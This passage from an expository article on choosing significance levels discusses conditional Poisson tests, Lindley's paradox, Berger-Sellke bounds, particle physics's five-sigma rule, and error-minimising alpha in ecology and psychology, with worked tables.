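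The comparison with the classical theory is less fair. "Optimal" here means best for one set of weights, whereas a uniformly most powerful test is best at every value, so such tests are much rarer. A classical statistician who accepted the same weights could cap ᾱ at 5% and minimise β̄, and the lemma would always supply a test. Neyman and Pearson made nearly this point in 1933, when they said that exact priors over the alternatives would pick out a best region at a fixed α. The generality therefore comes from the weights, not from minimising a sum of errors. Minimising the sum has the separate advantage of removing the fixed α.

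### Two counts with an unknown scale

Suppose a physicist counts the particles emitted by two radioactive samples, each for one hour. H0 is that the samples emit at the same rate, and H1 is that the second emits at three times the rate of the first. Neither hypothesis specifies the overall scale of the rates, which is a nuisance parameter. The first sample might emit two particles an hour or two hundred. Lehmann's first example in 1958 was a comparison of two such counts.

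Simple rules fail here because their α depends on the size of the rates. Suppose the physicist rejects H0 when the second count exceeds the first by five or more. If both samples emit two particles an hour on average, α is 1.3%. If both emit a hundred, α is about 38%, and as the rates grow it approaches 50%. This makes the worst-case α too high to be useful, and choosing a different fixed difference would not lower it much.

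In 1933, Neyman and Pearson dealt with this by accepting only tests with the same α at every value of the nuisance parameter, which they called similar tests. They saw that someone with priors might let α vary with the parameter, but thought it "hardly possible to put such a test into working form". They wanted to keep simple control of the first kind of error "as a matter of practical policy".

For two counts, the way to a similar test is to treat the total as given. Let X and Y be the counts, with Poisson distributions (the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate) and means λ and μ. The probability of observing the counts x and y is

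e^−(λ+μ) λˣ μʸ / (x! y!).

The total t = x + y also has a Poisson distribution, with mean λ + μ. Dividing the first probability by the probability of this total leaves

C(t, y) pʸ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ʸ, with p = μ/(λ + μ).

Given the total number of events, each event falls in the second sample independently with probability p, which doesn't depend on the unknown scale. H0 sets p to one half and H1 sets it to three quarters, so both hypotheses are now simple. A test with an α of 5% at every total has an α of 5% overall, whatever the scale.

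Only conditional tests are similar. Suppose a test has an α of 5% at every scale, and let g(t) be the amount by which its α at total t exceeds 5%. Then g(t) must average zero over a Poisson distribution with any mean m, so the power series Σ g(t)mᵗ/t! is zero for every m. A power series is zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero, so g(t) is zero at every total. Lehmann and Romano prove that the conditional test is the most powerful unbiased test for this problem and for a large class of others. The same method applied to two proportions gives Fisher's exact test, which is widely used in medicine and biology.

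Because counts are whole numbers, practical versions of these tests usually have an α somewhat below the nominal 5%. Given the total t, the likelihood ratio for the two hypotheses is 3ʸ/2ᵗ.

| Total events | Reject H0 if the second count is at least | α | β | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.763 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 0.383 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 59 | 0.044 | 0.00015 | 0.011 |

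Similarity thus requires the same level for every total, although a constant level proved wasteful with instruments of different precision. The total corresponds to the precision here, because it determines how informative the counts are but does not favour either hypothesis under the scale-free comparison. With 5 events, β is 24 times α. With 100 events, α is about 300 times β, and the test rejects equal rates for counts of 41 and 59, even though these counts are 90 times as probable under equal rates as under a threefold difference.

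No counting time fixed in advance is long enough to guarantee the physicist high power, because the scale might be so low that both samples probably emit nothing in that time. The power of a 5% test then falls towards 5%. Lehmann and Romano recommend counting until the total reaches a chosen number. If the physicist stops at 30 events and rejects H0 when at least 20 come from the second sample, α is 4.9% and the power is 89%, whatever the scale. This applies Pearson's advice to collect more data to a case where nobody knows how long the collection will take.

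### Lehmann's rule and the Bayes solution

When the total is not under the physicist's control, the level can still change with it. Lehmann first asked how far the choice of test can be narrowed by ruling out any test that has a uniformly higher expected loss than another. D. R. Truax had shown in 1955 that the user need only consider tests that reject H0 when the second count passes a cut-off C(t), which may depend on the total in any way. Lehmann proved that none of these tests is uniformly better than another, so the list cannot be shortened further this way. The similar test belongs to this large class, and choosing it or any other member requires a further principle.

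Lehmann proposed applying his rule of thumb, β = kα, at every total, and gave two reasons for using conditional error probabilities. The first was that the power at the observed total may be more relevant than an average over totals that did not occur, though he declined to pursue the difficulties this raises. The second, more practical reason was that the overall power depends on the unknown scale, and the conditional power is the best unbiased estimate of the overall power, meaning the one with the smallest variance among estimates that are right on average.

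The next table compares his rule, for k = 9, with a likelihood-ratio threshold of 3. The figures for his rule use a random draw at the cut-off to make β exactly 9α.

| Total events | α and β when β = 9α | α and β with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.073, 0.657 | 0.031, 0.763 |
| 20 | 0.035, 0.317 | 0.058, 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.0014, 0.0125 | 0.0018, 0.0094 |

Both rules require much stronger evidence than the 5% test when there are 100 events. Lehmann's rule thus avoids the problem he saw with a constant level, that it can make the supposedly worse error the more probable one. His test is no longer similar, since its overall α depends on how often each total occurs and therefore on the scale. But α still has an upper limit. In any sensible test α and β add up to at most 1, so kα is at most 1 − α, and α is at most 1/(k + 1). With k = 9, this limit is 10% at every total and therefore at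 every scale.

Lehmann and Romano give similar advice in their later textbook, although most of its theory concerns fixed levels. They recommend considering a higher α when power is poor and a lower one when α can be reduced without losing much power. They also say that someone who firmly believes H0 will set a very low level, which means that the prior informally affects the choice of α.

Lehmann noted that his rule's link with minimising the larger expected loss does not hold in the conditional version. That leaves the Bayes solution, the only one he thought could be logically convincing. In the counting problem, if the physicist's prior for the combined emission rate is the same under both hypotheses, each total is equally probable under both. The Bayes factor then reduces to 3ʸ/2ᵗ, and the best test applies the same threshold at every total. The last column of the table shows this test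 for a prior-loss ratio of 3. Over three studies with totals of 5, 20 and 100, the threshold of 3 produces fewer expected errors than the 5% test, whether H0 is true in all three (0.091 against 0.096) or H1 is (0.99 against 1.15).

### How much depends on the weights

The physicist could also reasonably assume that the same prior applies to the first sample's rate instead of the combined rate, for example because the first sample is ordinary background radiation that the laboratory has measured before. The total count is then informative, since a threefold increase in the second sample would raise it. For counts of 6 and 14, 3ʸ/2ᵗ is 4.6. With a gamma prior, a common choice for an unknown rate, the Bayes factor rises to 11.5 if the physicist expects about 5 background events with a standard deviation of 2.5. It falls to 2.3 if the physicist expects about 10 with a standard deviation of 5.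 With a prior-loss ratio of 3, the physicist would reject H0 only in the first case.

So far, H1 has been that the ratio is exactly 3. If H1 is only that the second rate is higher, the user also has to spread weight over the possible ratios. The results then vary even more for the same counts and the same treatment of the combined rate.

| Weights on the ratio of the rates under H1 | Bayes factor |
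|---|---|
| All on 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All on 3 | 4.6 |
| All on 10 | 0.16 |
| Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10 | 2.7 |
| Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 | 1.4 |
| Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.45 |

The last three rows show how a very wide prior favours H0. It puts most of its weight on enormous ratios that fit the data badly, which lowers the average for H1. The same effect causes Lindley's paradox. If the physicist removes the upper limit altogether, the weights can no longer add up to 1, so statisticians call the prior improper. Multiplying all its weights by 10 describes the same vague opinion equally well but makes the Bayes factor ten times as large, so the factor has no definite value.

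Another objection is that the average error rate can be low even when the rate is high for some of the values it covers. With a cut-off of three defective lamps, α averages 4.0% over the good batches in the manufacturer's records but is well above 5% for batches with 4% defective. The chemist's lopsided test does well on average but misses 78% of the cases in which contamination lowers the mean by 2 standard errors.

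The problem is worst when the weights are badly wrong. In Lehmann and Romano's example of a reading with an unknown centre, where the worst-case ceiling makes a useful test impossible, a Bayesian can give the centre a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rejecting H0 when the reading is more than 2.77 from zero then has an average α of 5% and a power of 36%. But if the centre is at 3, the test rejects a true H0 59% of the time. The added power depends on the belief that the centre is near zero, so the 5% average doesn't assure someone who doesn't share that belief that the error rate is low.

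Pericchi and Pereira prove that the average α of their best test, ᾱ, is always at most (1 − β̄)/k, where β̄ is the average β and k is the threshold. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps ᾱ at 5% or less. This limit applies to the weighted average and not to α at each value, so it reassures only people who accept the weights.

### What Bayesians reply

A Bayesian can reply that a method without priors still uses weights. The least favourable distribution for the lamps treats every good batch as exactly 4% defective, although the manufacturer's records may show that most have 2%. Ignoring such records discards information. The worst-case method is more attractive when there are no such records to base the weights on, or when the person who chooses the weights does not bear the consequences of errors.

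Pericchi and Pereira argue that averaging need not be purely subjective. They cite the Bayesian James Berger, who observed that in many situations statisticians have argued for averaging error rates on frequentist grounds. The weights can also follow a conventional formula or reflect which values matter in practice. If a new drug is of interest only when it is at least 10% more effective than the standard one, the user can set the losses to zero for smaller improvements. Pericchi and Pereira also mention the simpler option of putting all the weight on the point where an effect becomes important, as in the tests of 4% against 10% or a ratio of 1 against 3, but do not consider this a reasonable prior.

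They suggest basing the threshold on a judgement that researchers have already made. Suppose a team plans 20 observations with a standard deviation of 3 to decide between means of −1 and 1, and accepts an α of 5% and a β of 9%. This design implies a threshold of 1.6. If the team then obtains 100 observations, the same threshold gives an α of 0.03% and a β of about 0.05%, whereas a 5% test would have a β below one in a million. This is a sensible way to adapt a carefully planned study to a different sample size, but it only provides the ratio of a to b and doesn't help with the weights within each hypothesis.

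One way to handle improper priors is to require that they be "predictively matched". This means that any sample just large enough to give a proper posterior under both hypotheses has the same averaged likelihood under each, so neither hypothesis gains from an arbitrary constant. An example is the comparison of a normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, when the centre and scale are unknown in both. With the usual improper prior, any two different observations have the same averaged likelihood under both models, so the Bayes factor for a larger sample is well defined.

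Pericchi and Pereira conclude that their optimality result also holds for matched priors. In their proof, they set aside the smallest sample, use it to update the priors, and minimise the average errors in the remaining data. This establishes a narrower result than the original, because the weights in those averages depend on the observations set aside. Matching is easiest when both hypotheses have the same kind of unknowns. The scale of the physicist's counts appears in both hypotheses, so an arbitrary constant in its prior can cancel. The ratio of the rates is unknown only under H1, so the arbitrary constant in an unlimited, evenly spread prior for it cannot cancel.

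For a parameter of that kind, a user without a settled prior can still find out how much the weights could matter. If the prior for the combined rate is the same under both hypotheses, the Bayes factor is a weighted average of likelihood ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For counts of 6 and 14, the largest is 5.2, at the best-fitting rate ratio of 14 to 6. A physicist with a prior-loss ratio of 10 should therefore not reject H0, whatever the weights. A physicist with a prior-loss ratio of 3 has to decide how large an increase to expect, because weights concentrated near a rate ratio of 3 lead to rejection and weights spread evenly from 1 to 10 do not.

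## An exact value tested with a very large sample

The physicist's two counts gave less support to H1 as the weights spread over more values. If H0 gives a parameter one exact value and the sample is very large, the same effect can cause data that are significant at 5% to raise the probability of H0. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys noticed this in the 1930s while developing Bayesian tests, but most people know it as Lindley's paradox, after Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957).

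### A significant result that favours H0

The n observations come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1. Under H0, θ is exactly zero. Under H1, θ is not zero and has a standard normal prior, so it probably lies between −2 and 2. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of one half. Berger and Sellke (1987) used the same set-up in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*.

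Only the sample mean x̄ matters here. Under H0, it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Under H1, it is the sum of θ and an independent error, so its variance is 1 + 1/n. The Bayes factor for H0 is the first density divided by the second, which is the reciprocal of the ratio in the earlier examples, so values above 1 favour H0. Let z = √n·x̄ be the distance of the sample mean from zero in standard errors. The constants in the two densities leave a factor of √(1 + n), and the exponents leave −z²/2 + z²/(2(n + 1)). The Bayes factor for H0 is therefore

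B = √(1 + n) · exp(−z²n / (2(n + 1))).

Suppose the result is always 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a two-sided 5% test just rejects H0.

| Observations | Sample mean | Bayes factor for H0 | Posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 15 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 147 | 99.3% |

The p-value is 0.05 in every row, but above about 42 observations the data favour H0. With a million observations, a sample mean of 0.002 is somewhat unusual if θ is zero. If H1 is true, however, θ could be anywhere between about −2 and 2, so the mean would be very unlikely to land this close to zero.

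### The fixed level and the lump of probability

One cause of the conflict is that the significance level stays the same as the sample grows. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) isolates this cause with an example that needs no prior. A physicist counts 10 events when H0 predicts 1 and H1 predicts 10. A second run lasts ten times as long, so H0 predicts 10 events and H1 predicts 100. This time the physicist counts 31. The p-value is about one in ten million in both runs, but the first count favours H1 by more than a million to one, and the second favours H0 by more than a hundred million to one.

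A 5% test on a precise instrument had the same fault, which a constant likelihood-ratio threshold corrects. Lindley remarked that Neyman-Pearson theory does not justify keeping the level fixed. A count of 31 also fits H0 very badly, so a physicist might well doubt both hypotheses. In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins (2013) makes this point about similar cases.

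In Lindley's problem, H1 always includes a value of θ that fits the data well. If θ equals the sample mean, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero is 6.8 times as probable as it is under H0, whatever the sample size. The Bayes factor can favour H0 only because the prior spreads H1's probability over many values that fit badly, while it puts half of the total probability on the single value in H0.

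To see what the lump does, suppose that θ simply has a standard normal prior, and test whether it is at most zero or above zero. After the data, θ is normal with mean nx̄/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1), so the probability that it is at most zero is

Φ(−z√(n/(n + 1))).

For z = 1.96, the posterior probability of H0 is 3.1% with 10 observations, 2.6% with 100, and 2.5% with 10,000 or more. The one-sided p-value is 2.5%, so the conflict disappears, even though z is still the same at every sample size. In 1987, George Casella and Roger Berger studied one-sided tests more generally and found that in many of them, priors that treat the two sides evenly can make the posterior probability of H0 as low as the p-value, or lower.

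A constant significance level can be the right rule if the prior doesn't put a lump of probability on the exact value. If wrongly rejecting H0 is 39 times as bad as wrongly failing to reject it, a Bayesian rejects H0 when its posterior probability is below 2.5%. In large samples, this rule is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

Making the test one-sided doesn't solve the problem if the prior still puts a lump of probability on exactly zero. Suppose θ can't be negative, H0 still says that θ is exactly zero, and H1 puts all its weight on positive values. This roughly halves the Bayes factor for H0, but with 10,000 observations it is still 7.5. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, likewise says that p-values and posterior probabilities disagree mainly in tests of precise hypotheses. He says the two are often similar for one-sided hypotheses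 such as "θ is at most zero", though he also cites a paper with a different view.

### How strong the evidence against H0 can be

Lindley's paradox needs a fairly large sample, but Berger and Sellke's criticism applies at any sample size. With the probability of H0 again starting at one half, they calculated how low its posterior probability could be if the prior under H1 were as favourable to H1 as possible, even if that meant choosing the prior after seeing the data.

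| Priors allowed under H1 | Lowest probability of H0 at p = 0.05 | Lowest at p = 0.01 | Highest Bayes factor for H1 at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 12.8% | 3.5% | 6.8 |
| Symmetric about zero | 22.7% | 6.8% | 3.4 |
| Symmetric, and never rising away from zero | 29.0% | 10.9% | 2.4 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.1 |

The first row puts all the prior weight under H1 on the observed mean, which nobody could have known beforehand. Even then, the posterior probability of H0 is 12.8%. To lower it to 5% with a symmetric prior under H1, a Bayesian would have to start with a probability of only 15% for H0 and choose the spread most favourable to H1.

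Berger and Sellke also make the point with frequencies. An astronomer looks back at many tests, half of which had a true null hypothesis, and selects those with results between 1.96 and 2 standard errors from zero. H0 was true in at least 22% of the selected tests. This is consistent with the 5% error rate, which covers only tests where H0 is true. According to Berger's 2003 paper, H0 is typically true in over 50% of such borderline results, and in at least 72% if 90% of all the null hypotheses tested were true.

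Berger and Sellke criticised the p-value as a measure of evidence and set aside error rates fixed in advance, but their bounds still matter to someone choosing a threshold. At 1.96 standard errors, the Bayes factor for H1 cannot exceed 6.8 under any prior, so a user with a prior-loss ratio of 10 should not reject H0, while a user with a ratio of 1 may well be right to reject it. The bounds are therefore a stronger objection to the 5% level for people who consider a type I error much more serious than a type II error, although that is the usual reason for fixing a low level.

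### The reply that the prior is to blame

Defenders of fixed levels can answer that the conflict comes from a strange prior. In the example, the prior gives a probability of 50% to the value zero and only 1.2% in total to all other values within 0.03 of it. Cousins collects similar objections. Casella and Berger wrote that most researchers would not give H0 a probability of 50%, because they often run an experiment to disprove it. The Bayesian Joseph Kadane looked for 15 years for a case in which he might seriously believe an exact null hypothesis, and found one, a test of an astrologer.

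The lump also has consequences that trouble some Bayesians. Suppose θ is 0.02 and there are 10,000 observations. With a prior-loss ratio of 1, the Bayesian test rejects H0 only when |z| exceeds 3.04, so it misses the effect 85% of the time. The 5% test misses it 48% of the time. José Bernardo found it hard to accept a procedure that goes wrong in such circumstances, and proposed one that puts no lump on H0. A defender of the lump can say that the prior treats effects this small as very rare, which is a good answer for someone who believes they are.

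Maurice Bartlett pointed out within months of Lindley's paper that the spread of the prior under H1 matters too. If its standard deviation is τ instead of 1, nτ² replaces n throughout the formula for B. Making the prior ten times as wide therefore has the same effect as collecting 100 times as many observations with the same z. With 100 observations and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for H0 is 0.8 if τ is 0.5 and 1.5 if τ is 1. Even in samples of ordinary size, two Bayesians with the same data and the same kind of prior can reach opposite conclusions because they chose different scales. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) is about this reversal.

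*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) attributes the conflict to testing an exact value instead of a small range of acceptable values. Suppose that deviations below 0.01 don't matter. With a million observations and a sample mean of 0.002, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to 0.004. A frequentist who tested the range would not reject H0, and neither would the Bayesian. In smaller samples, an exact value approximates the range well. Berger and Sellke proved that, for z = 1.96, their bound for symmetric priors stays the same if H0 allows deviations of up to 0.96 standard errors. With a range of ±0.01, this result applies to samples of up to about 9,200 observations.

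This resolves the paradox where the exact value was only a convenience, but sometimes people have good reason to believe in an exact value. Lindley's example was genetic linkage. Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked, so in a species with 20 chromosomes of similar length, two genes have a prior probability of about 95% of being exactly unlinked. Cousins gives examples from particle physics, such as whether protons decay. Experiments have searched for rates of around one decay per proton in 10³² years, while the accepted theory allows only a rate smaller by many orders of magnitude. He says the paradox can arise as long as the range of values under H0 is much narrower than the measurement error, and the measurement error is much smaller than the range under H1. He considers these conditions common in particle physics.

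### A level that falls as the sample grows

People who have good reason for the lump can avoid the conflict by lowering the level in larger samples. If they minimise a weighted sum of α and the average β, they reject H0 when the Bayes factor for H1 exceeds the prior-loss ratio k. In the normal example, this means rejecting H0 when

z² > (1 + 1/n) · (log(1 + n) + 2 log k).

With k = 1, the formula gives the following schedule.

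| Observations | Reject H0 when z is beyond ± | α | Average β | Sum of α and β | Sum for the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.104 | 0.376 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 0.031 | 0.170 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 0.0024 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.052 |

The 5% level does almost as well up to 100 observations. With larger samples, the sum of its two error rates still can't fall below 0.05, while the sum for the falling level approaches zero. A prior-loss ratio of 3 would lower the level for 100 observations from 3.1% to 0.9%.

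Gannon, Pereira and Polpo (2019), in *Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels*, recommend this method for general use as a way to keep significance tests while abandoning the constant level. In one of their examples, a trial compares two treatments with eight patients each, and one patient recovers on the old treatment and four on the new. With equal priors on the hypotheses, equal losses and uniform priors on the recovery rates, the best level is 12.45%, and the test rejects the hypothesis of equal rates. With 20 patients in each group, the best level is 9.95%. Rejecting the hypothesis in the eight-patient example may seem too lenient, because the Bayes factor in favour of a difference is only 1.5, which is enough only if a false claim of a difference is no worse than a missed one.

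Their calculations also show that the total number of patients is a poor guide to the right level. A trial with groups of 60 and 10 has higher rates of both types of error than one with two groups of 20. The schedule should therefore be based on the precision of the comparison, as it was for the two instruments.

How fast the significance level should fall as the sample grows depends on which alternatives matter. In the table above, α falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, because H1 includes values very close to zero. Kim (2016), in *How to Choose the Level of Significance*, considers a single alternative, a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and keeps α equal to β. The level is then 35% for 10 observations, 11% for 100 and 1.5% for 300. A test fixed at 5% has a β of 80% for 10 observations and 0.4% for 300.

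In 2008, Scott Berry and Kert Viele linked Bayes factors to tests with a random sample size. A random sample size is like Cox's random choice of instrument, so using the same likelihood-ratio threshold for every sample size again avoids the unnecessary total risk that Malinsky found in a constant significance level. I. J. Good proposed a simpler correction, which multiplies the p-value by √(n/100), so a p-value of 0.05 from 10,000 observations would count as 0.5. According to Cousins, Good's rule seems to have attracted no following.

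Bartlett and Cox suggested that the level might not need to fall as n grows, because researchers who expect a small effect usually plan a large sample, so τ may shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In that case nτ² stays the same from study to study, and so does the best level. With equal priors and losses, that level is 5% if τ is about 6.4 standard errors. This is a good defence of constant levels when researchers chose the sample size with the expected effect in mind, but a poor one for large sets of existing records. Kim reports that finance researchers almost always use the conventional levels, even with huge samples.

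### The five-sigma rule

Particle physicists already use a significance level much lower than 5%. To claim a discovery, they require a result at least five standard deviations, or five sigma, above what H0 predicts. This corresponds to a one-sided α of about 3 in ten million. H0 is usually the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, and H1 adds a particle or force of unknown strength.

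The five-sigma rule began as a correction for searching in many places. In the 1960s, physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the rule to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. At Luis Alvarez's laboratory in Berkeley, a computer program hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own.

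Physicists also give reasons unrelated to the number of places searched. Many three- and four-sigma effects have vanished when more data came in. Experimenters may have underestimated their systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated detector. A false discovery does harm because other physicists reorganise their work around it. Lyons adds that physicists demand more evidence for claims they find improbable, which he calls a "subconscious Bayes' factor". *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) includes the same reason.

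So the rule partly accounts for low priors and the harm of false discoveries, and figures from Cousins give a rough check of how well it does so. An experiment in the 1980s searched for a decay of the neutral kaon that the Standard Model forbids at any measurable rate. Cousins gave the decay a prior probability of about 1% and thought its rate, if it occurred, would be on a scale of about 10⁻⁸. The experimenters planned to measure the rate to within about 10⁻¹². If a false discovery and a missed one are equally serious and the measurement errors are normal, these figures give a threshold of 5.1 sigma. The first version of the experiment reached only 10⁻¹¹, which lowers the threshold to 4.6. If a false discovery is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for the planned experiment rises only to 5.6.

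Five sigma is therefore about right for a sceptical physicist in a search of this kind, although Cousins would still assign a probability of about 65% to the decay not occurring after a five-sigma result at the planned precision. A fixed five-sigma level remains open to Lindley's paradox, but with equal priors such a result would favour H0 only if the range of values under H1 were hundreds of thousands of times the measurement error.

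Physicists use a far more lenient level to rule out a proposed particle, usually 95% confidence, which means accepting a 5% risk of excluding a real one. Grosso and colleagues explain that wrongly excluding a particle has less serious consequences, because someone can still find it later. They add that exclusion needs no correction for searching in many places, because physicists test each mass separately.

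### One figure for every search

Lyons called a uniform five-sigma rule "far too blunt a tool" because priors, the consequences of error and the number of places searched differ greatly between experiments. To provoke discussion, he suggested a graded set of levels, which apply after some correction for the number of places searched.

| Search | Would it be a surprise? | Impact | Suggested level | α |
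|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | no | low | 3 sigma | 1 in 740 |
| Neutrino oscillations | medium | high | 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 |
| Higgs boson | medium | very high | 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Supersymmetric partners of known particles | yes | very high | 7 sigma | 1 in 780 billion |
| Neutrinos faster than light | enormous | enormous | over 8 sigma | under 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The first row is the clearest case against the rule. The Standard Model predicted that top quarks would appear singly as well as in pairs, and hardly anyone believed the H0 that they appear only in pairs. Suppose a physicist gives such an H0 a probability of 1%, and the predicted signal is five standard errors. A three-sigma result favours the prediction by 12 to 1, which makes the posterior odds about 1,200 to 1. Waiting for five sigma adds almost nothing to the physicist's confidence that the process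 exists.

Raising the level also protects poorly against systematic errors. If physicists have underestimated a dominant systematic error by a factor of 2, five sigma is really 2.5, and the p-value is about 20,000 times as large as they think. A bigger mistake can produce any number of sigmas. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos faster than light at six sigma, and later found a badly connected optical cable. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that the main doubt probably shifts from chance to systematic error at around three sigma, after allowing for the number of places searched. Cousins has recommended calculating how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma, and then judging whether errors of that size are plausible. Unlike raising the level, this does not penalise experiments whose systematic errors are small.

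The main argument for keeping a single threshold is that rival teams can't adjust it to suit their results. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) admits that the choice of five sigma is arbitrary, but says it is useful to have a threshold that competing collaborations share and know beforehand. That is a good reason to fix a threshold in advance, but it would support Lyons's graded list equally well if physicists agreed on the list before collecting data.

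Physicists still use the word "discovery" for results that reach five sigma, usually before any correction for the number of places searched. They can now calculate that correction for a single search. In its 2012 paper on the Higgs boson, the ATLAS team reported 5.9 sigma at the observed mass and 5.1 sigma after correcting for all the masses it had searched. In other searches, five sigma before the correction can mean only three or four after it. Grosso and colleagues propose applying the five-sigma rule to the corrected figure, so that every search for new physics has the same margin of safety. They think a lower threshold may be appropriate for processes that the Standard Model predicts, and describe that distinction as ultimately Bayesian.

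Cousins had earlier listed using five sigma after such a correction among the ways physicists apply the rule without much thought, since the rule was originally meant to provide that correction. Grosso and colleagues reply that correcting for one search doesn't account for the hundreds of others under way. They are right that those searches matter, but the margin left for them is still a guess. It also penalizes an experiment that measures a single quantity as much as one that scans thousands of histograms, which Lyons had called illogical in 2013.

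Cousins doubts that experienced physicists follow the rule mechanically. He thinks they weigh the p-value together with the confidence interval, their prior belief in H0 and the consequences of being wrong. Particle physicists routinely publish confidence intervals, so readers can use their own priors to work out a Bayes factor, at least roughly. They cannot do this if a report gives only the number of sigmas, because that leaves out the measurement error.

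## Setting a level for each study in ecology and psychology

Lyons wanted a different significance level for each kind of search, while some ecologists and psychologists would calculate one for each study. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) published a procedure and computer code for doing this in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*. They work in ecology, where a missed effect can do as much harm as a false alarm. They warn that if everyone tests for environmental damage at 5%, an industry can commission a study too small to detect anything but extreme damage and then report no significant effect.

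The user first names a critical effect size, the smallest effect that would matter if it were real. Given the sample size and the spread of the data, this fixes β for every α. A computer then tries many values of α, works out β for each, and picks the α with the lowest weighted average

(Cα + β)/(C + 1),

where C is the cost of a type I error divided by the cost of a type II error. A user who knows the prior probabilities can include them too, and C then becomes the prior-loss ratio. For users who know neither, Mudge and colleagues recommend treating the hypotheses as equally probable and the errors as equally serious, which leaves a plain average of α and β.

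Specifying a single effect size turns a composite H1 into a simple one, apart from its direction. The procedure is therefore the Bayes solution for two simple hypotheses, except that the user looks for the best α instead of the best threshold.

### Tadpoles, genes and crops

Mudge and colleagues reanalysed three published examples. In the first, a biologist asked whether frogs had recovered three years after introduced trout were removed from three mountain lakes. These lakes averaged 10.1 tadpoles per 10 metres of shore, compared with 29.6 in eight lakes that had never held fish. The p-value was 0.14, and the biologist reported no significant difference. The reanalysis used equal weights and three critical effect sizes, measured in standard deviations.

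| Smallest difference that matters | β at the 5% level | Average error at 5% | Optimal α | β at the optimal α | Average error at the optimal α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.493 | 0.272 | 0.191 | 0.212 | 0.202 |
| 1.0 | 0.738 | 0.394 | 0.266 | 0.372 | 0.319 |
| 0.5 | 0.898 | 0.474 | 0.323 | 0.563 | 0.443 |

The p-value is below all three optimal levels, so Mudge and colleagues concluded that the biologist had made the wrong decision, although they added that 11 lakes were too few for any strong conclusion. That caveat deserves more emphasis than their conclusion, because the data are only about 1.6 times as probable if the two kinds of lake differ by 1.5 standard deviations as if they do not differ. Someone with a prior-loss ratio of 1 would reject the hypothesis of no difference on that evidence, but someone with a ratio of 2 would not.

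The optimal level also rises as the critical effect gets smaller. Small effects are hard to detect, so catching some of them requires accepting more false alarms. In a two-sided test of normal data with equal weights, the level approaches 32% as the effect shrinks to zero. The average error is then close to 50%, about the same as guessing at random.

The second example was a study of 43 men, with a p-value of 0.0012. The activity of a set of genes in the men's muscles explained 22% of the variation in their aerobic capacity. If the smallest relationship that matters explains 25% of the variation, the optimal level is 5.3%, close to the conventional 5%. If it explains 50%, the level is 0.4%. If it explains 75%, the level is 0.003%, and the result is no longer significant. This means only that the data are more consistent with no relationship than with a very strong one. It doesn't show that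 the genes and aerobic capacity are unrelated, and the p-value makes that hard to believe. Mudge and colleagues thought that researchers would rarely set the critical effect so high.

The third example, from a statistics textbook, compares crop yields on three soils, with ten fields of each and a p-value of 0.025. The critical effect is a spread between the soil averages as large as the spread between fields on the same soil. The optimal level is 0.7% if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed difference, 1.4% if the two are equally bad, and 2.8% if a missed difference is four times as bad. The result is significant only in the last case. A 5% level would be optimal only if a missed difference were roughly 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

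The conventional level was therefore too strict for the tadpoles and too lenient for the crops. The costs of the two kinds of error can also be so unequal that the data shouldn't change the decision. Scott Field and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the managers of a koala population should always act as if it were declining, which amounts to an α of 100%.

### Two groups of 64

The procedure spread to psychology through *Justify Your Alpha* (Maier and Lakens, 2022), a primer that suggests either minimising the combined rate of Type I and Type II errors or balancing the two rates. The accompanying software, JustifyAlpha, calculates the significance level.

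Suppose a psychologist compares two groups of 64 people and considers half a standard deviation the smallest difference worth detecting. A two-sided test at the 5% level then has 80% power, the usual target in planning a study. If the two types of error are equally serious and the two hypotheses are equally likely, the optimal α is about 0.10, with a β of 0.12. The average of the two error rates is then 0.111, compared with 0.124 at the 5% level. In 2,000 such studies, with H0 true in half of them, a 5% level leads to 50 false alarms and 199 missed effects, while a 10% level leads to 100 false alarms and 121 missed effects.

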